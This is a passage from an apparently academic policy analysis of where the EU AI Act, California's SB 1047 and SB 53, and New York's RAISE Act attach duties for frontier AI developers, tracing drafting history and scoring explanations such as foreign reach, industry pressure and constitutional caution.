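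| Before use or release | The developer must assess the model and add safeguards. From 2028 it also needs an outside auditor's certificate. | The developer publishes a transparency report at release. Large developers send the state summaries of internal-use assessments. |
| If the risk of severe harm is unreasonable | The developer may not release the model. | The developer may release it. |
| After a safety incident | The developer reports within 72 hours. | The developer normally reports within 15 days. |

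The customer checks were meant to make training visible. Cluster operators would have kept records for seven years and given them to the state on request. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at full speed. A cluster built only for Developer D would have fallen just below that limit, because D's 37,000 chips have a combined peak of about 7.4 × 10^19 in the 8-bit format. Still, the bill shows that legislators who worry about unseen training can ask computing suppliers to report it before a release.

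Opponents of the bill brought up its reach before its sponsor, Scott Wiener, did. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, warned that "non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written" and that innovation would move out of the state. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied on 1 July that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. He named Miami and Austin as the supposed alternatives to San Francisco, so he seems to have been thinking of other American cities more than foreign ones.

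He repeated the point to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, in August. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he wrote that a company that did any business in the state could not avoid the duties by developing its model elsewhere. He reasoned that this protected residents without putting Californian companies at an unfair disadvantage.

The bill's sponsor said that its trigger was doing business in the state, and he gave reach as a reason for it. This is the nearest any Californian source comes to confirming the reach explanation. But his evidence also undermines the claim that reach explains why duties attach at the market stage. On his reading, a sale in Los Angeles could bring a developer under a law that imposed duties before training, so California did not need to move the duties towards release to cover outsiders.

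The June version's definition of a developer also weakens his reading. It referred to whoever trained a covered model and did not mention business in California. Wiener compared the bill to the state's privacy law, but that law expressly covers companies that do business in the state. If reach had been a central aim, the drafters could have secured it with a few words. Because they didn't, his letters look more like a defence of a finished bill than a record of how he designed it.

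When a statute sets no territorial limit, California courts presume that the legislature meant to regulate only conduct inside the state. Legislators may still have left out a limit to extend the law's reach as far as possible, but that would have been a poor strategy.

### The veto

OpenAI argued in its letter opposing SB 1047 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the claim that companies would flee a "tired argument" and again pointed to their customers in the state. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill and criticized its shutdown requirements, its liability provisions, and its customer checks, which it called "industry-killing."

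The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) opposed the bill, warning that if California restricted its own companies, they might not develop technology to protect residents from models built by developers beyond the state's jurisdiction. This argument assumes that California can't control those developers, whereas Wiener claimed it could.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out large, expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He also stressed that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He didn't mention foreign developers or complain that the duties began before training.

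Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 gives some support to the explanation that legislators attach duties at the market stage because harm occurs where people use a system. A governor who wants the rules to depend on the setting in which people use a system has a reason to regulate deployment. But SB 53, the bill's successor, didn't follow this advice. It kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its duties still don't depend on whether a hospital or a games company uses the model. The veto therefore doesn't explain why SB 53 took the form it did.

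### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, which reported in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. They expected California to influence the rest of the world mainly by providing a "blueprint" for others. That would be a de jure Brussels effect rather than extraterritorial reach, since other governments would be enforcing their own rules. They also wanted states to align their rules with those elsewhere, so that developers would not face a patchwork of requirements.

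The working group had foreign developers in mind. Its March 2025 examples of frontier models included ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The Assembly committee also named DeepSeek's R1 in its analyses of SB 53. But training R1's base model took only about a thirtieth of the compute set as the bill's threshold, so a legislator whose main aim was to regulate DeepSeek would have chosen a lower number.

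The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 in July as a "light-touch" successor to SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's pre-training duties, customer checks and ban on releasing dangerous models. But the committee defended a duty to publish assessments of internal use, because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". This defence is hard to reconcile with a general preference for attaching duties at the market stage.

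By September, the bill had changed again. In its later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that answered opponents' concerns. They included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of having to publish them. None of the listed changes concerned where a developer trained its model or had its head office.

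The penalties show how much lighter the law became. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. If D's training run cost $210 million to $415 million, as estimated earlier, the maximum would have been $21 million to $41.5 million. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

Industry pressure therefore explains much of the change from SB 1047 to SB 53, including the removal of duties that applied before training, but it explains less about the duties that survived. The internal-use assessments became secret because companies objected, but they are still required, and the safety framework still covers the security of unreleased models.

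The legislature's findings in SB 53 don't mention foreign or out-of-state developers. They refer to California's lead in AI, the danger of burdening smaller companies and the uneven quality of developers' voluntary reports, according to AGORA's copy of the law. When the state's technology department recommends new thresholds, the law requires it to consider whether a company can know that it is covered "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, and whether outsiders can verify this. The drafters evidently cared about visibility, but they tried to improve it before release as well.

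### New York

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the main duties applied before deployment. A developer had to write a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and add safeguards, and it could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. But "deploy" included using a model as well as offering it to others, so even in this version the duties could apply to a model that never reached the market.

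It also contained the clause that limits the Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The clause partly supports the reach explanation, because a legislature that wants to cover as many developers as possible has a reason to list several triggers. But the Act applies "only" to models with one of these links, a restriction we would expect from a legislature that was cautious about constitutional limits. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

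Another provision may have been aimed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The June version covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek had recently put the cost of V3's main training run at about $5.6 million, and its methods were widely discussed in early 2025. But American companies distil models too, and the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which DeepSeek may not have done.

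The sponsors' public comments were mostly about matters other than foreign reach. Gounardes told the news site TechCrunch in June 2025 that he had designed the bill to avoid discouraging start-ups and academic researchers. Bores told the same site that he saw no economic reason for companies to withhold their models from New York. Like Wiener, he was responding to the threat of withdrawal, and his answer depends on the size of the state's market. It shows that he expected the market to keep developers within the law's reach, but not that he chose deployment as the trigger for that reason.

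As in California, opponents of the bill cited foreign rivals. Anjney Midha of a16z complained that it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. If supporters had been thinking mainly about Chinese models, the natural reply would have been that the bill would cover those too if companies offered them in New York.

Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated the amendment that replaced most of the Act with text from SB 53. This weakened the law and also made it less dependent on deployment, because a large developer must now have a safety framework whether or not it is about to release a model. Copying California explains the final text better than any theory about the best stage to regulate. When Hochul announced the deal, she presented the law as building on California's and creating a common standard among leading technology states.

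### Scoring the explanations

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for the stage at which each of the three laws attaches its duties. "Strong" means the drafting history or the text clearly supports the explanation, and "weak" means they mostly count against it. The explanations are compatible, so one law may have more than one strong rating.

| Explanation | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
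|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign reach | Partial: the Commission insisted on covering foreign providers but did not compare stages. | Weak: the findings ignore outsiders, and only one main duty depends on deployment. | Partial: the Act lists several triggers, but also limits itself to them. |
| Reuse of existing law | Strong: the trigger comes from product-safety law. | Partial: the threshold and several ideas come from SB 1047. | Strong: much of the final text comes from SB 53. |
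| Protection of research | Partial: the exemptions came after the trigger. | Weak: the law covers some work before release. | Partial: a sponsor mentioned it, and some universities are exempt. |
| Visibility of release | Weak: providers must notify the Commission about training. | Weak: the state also asks about internal use. | Weak: developers must register before development too. |
| Harm at the point of use | Partial: this fits the rules for systems better than those for models. | Weak: the committee stressed risks before deployment. | Weak: the Act covers models that never reach a customer. |
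| Industry pressure | Partial: it affected how strict the duties were. | Strong: objections removed the duties before training. | Partial: the amendment weakened the duties but tied fewer of them to deployment. |
| Constitutional caution | Does not apply. | Weak: the law names no link with California. | Strong: the scope clause requires a link with New York. |

The ratings are rough, and the one for industry pressure in California is the most debatable. Wiener might have left out duties that apply before training because the working group had recommended transparency, rather than because companies had complained. The two causes are hard to separate, since the governor convened the group after vetoing a bill that the companies had opposed.

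The idea that legislators chose the market stage for its foreign reach has the least support in the drafting documents, where it should be easiest to confirm. Drafters had little reason to hide a wish to cover foreign companies, since doing so is popular with local ones. The Commission stated that wish openly in 2020, and Wiener did so in 2024 when opponents challenged him. If either had also chosen the market stage for that reason, we would expect to find it in the documents, which discuss many other reasons.

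### Motive, welcome effect or later justification?

EU legislators wanted the AI Act to cover foreign providers, but that is probably not why they attached duties to placing a model on the market rather than to training it. Recital 106 comes closest to giving foreign reach as a reason for that choice, since it is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training models in countries with weaker copyright rules. But it concerns only the copyright duty, and negotiators added it after the market trigger was in place.

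In California, reach seems to have been mostly a justification that became useful once opponents predicted that companies would leave, though it may well have been sincere. A senator from San Francisco had good reason to want a competitor in Texas to face the same duties. But he used that justification for SB 1047, whose duties began before training, so it can't explain why SB 53 has fewer duties that apply before training.

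New York's legislators probably welcomed the law's reach beyond the state. New York has few frontier developers, and a law covering only them would have done very little. Bores relied on the market's value to keep companies in New York, but the scope clause would have been narrower and simpler if he and Gounardes had wanted only to regulate sales.

The question also presupposes a preference for the market stage that appears mainly in the AI Act's trigger. Even under that Act, the Commission reads some duties as beginning before training. Most of SB 53's main duties can also apply before deployment, and New York's disclosure statement can be due before a developer trains a model that it never intends to sell.
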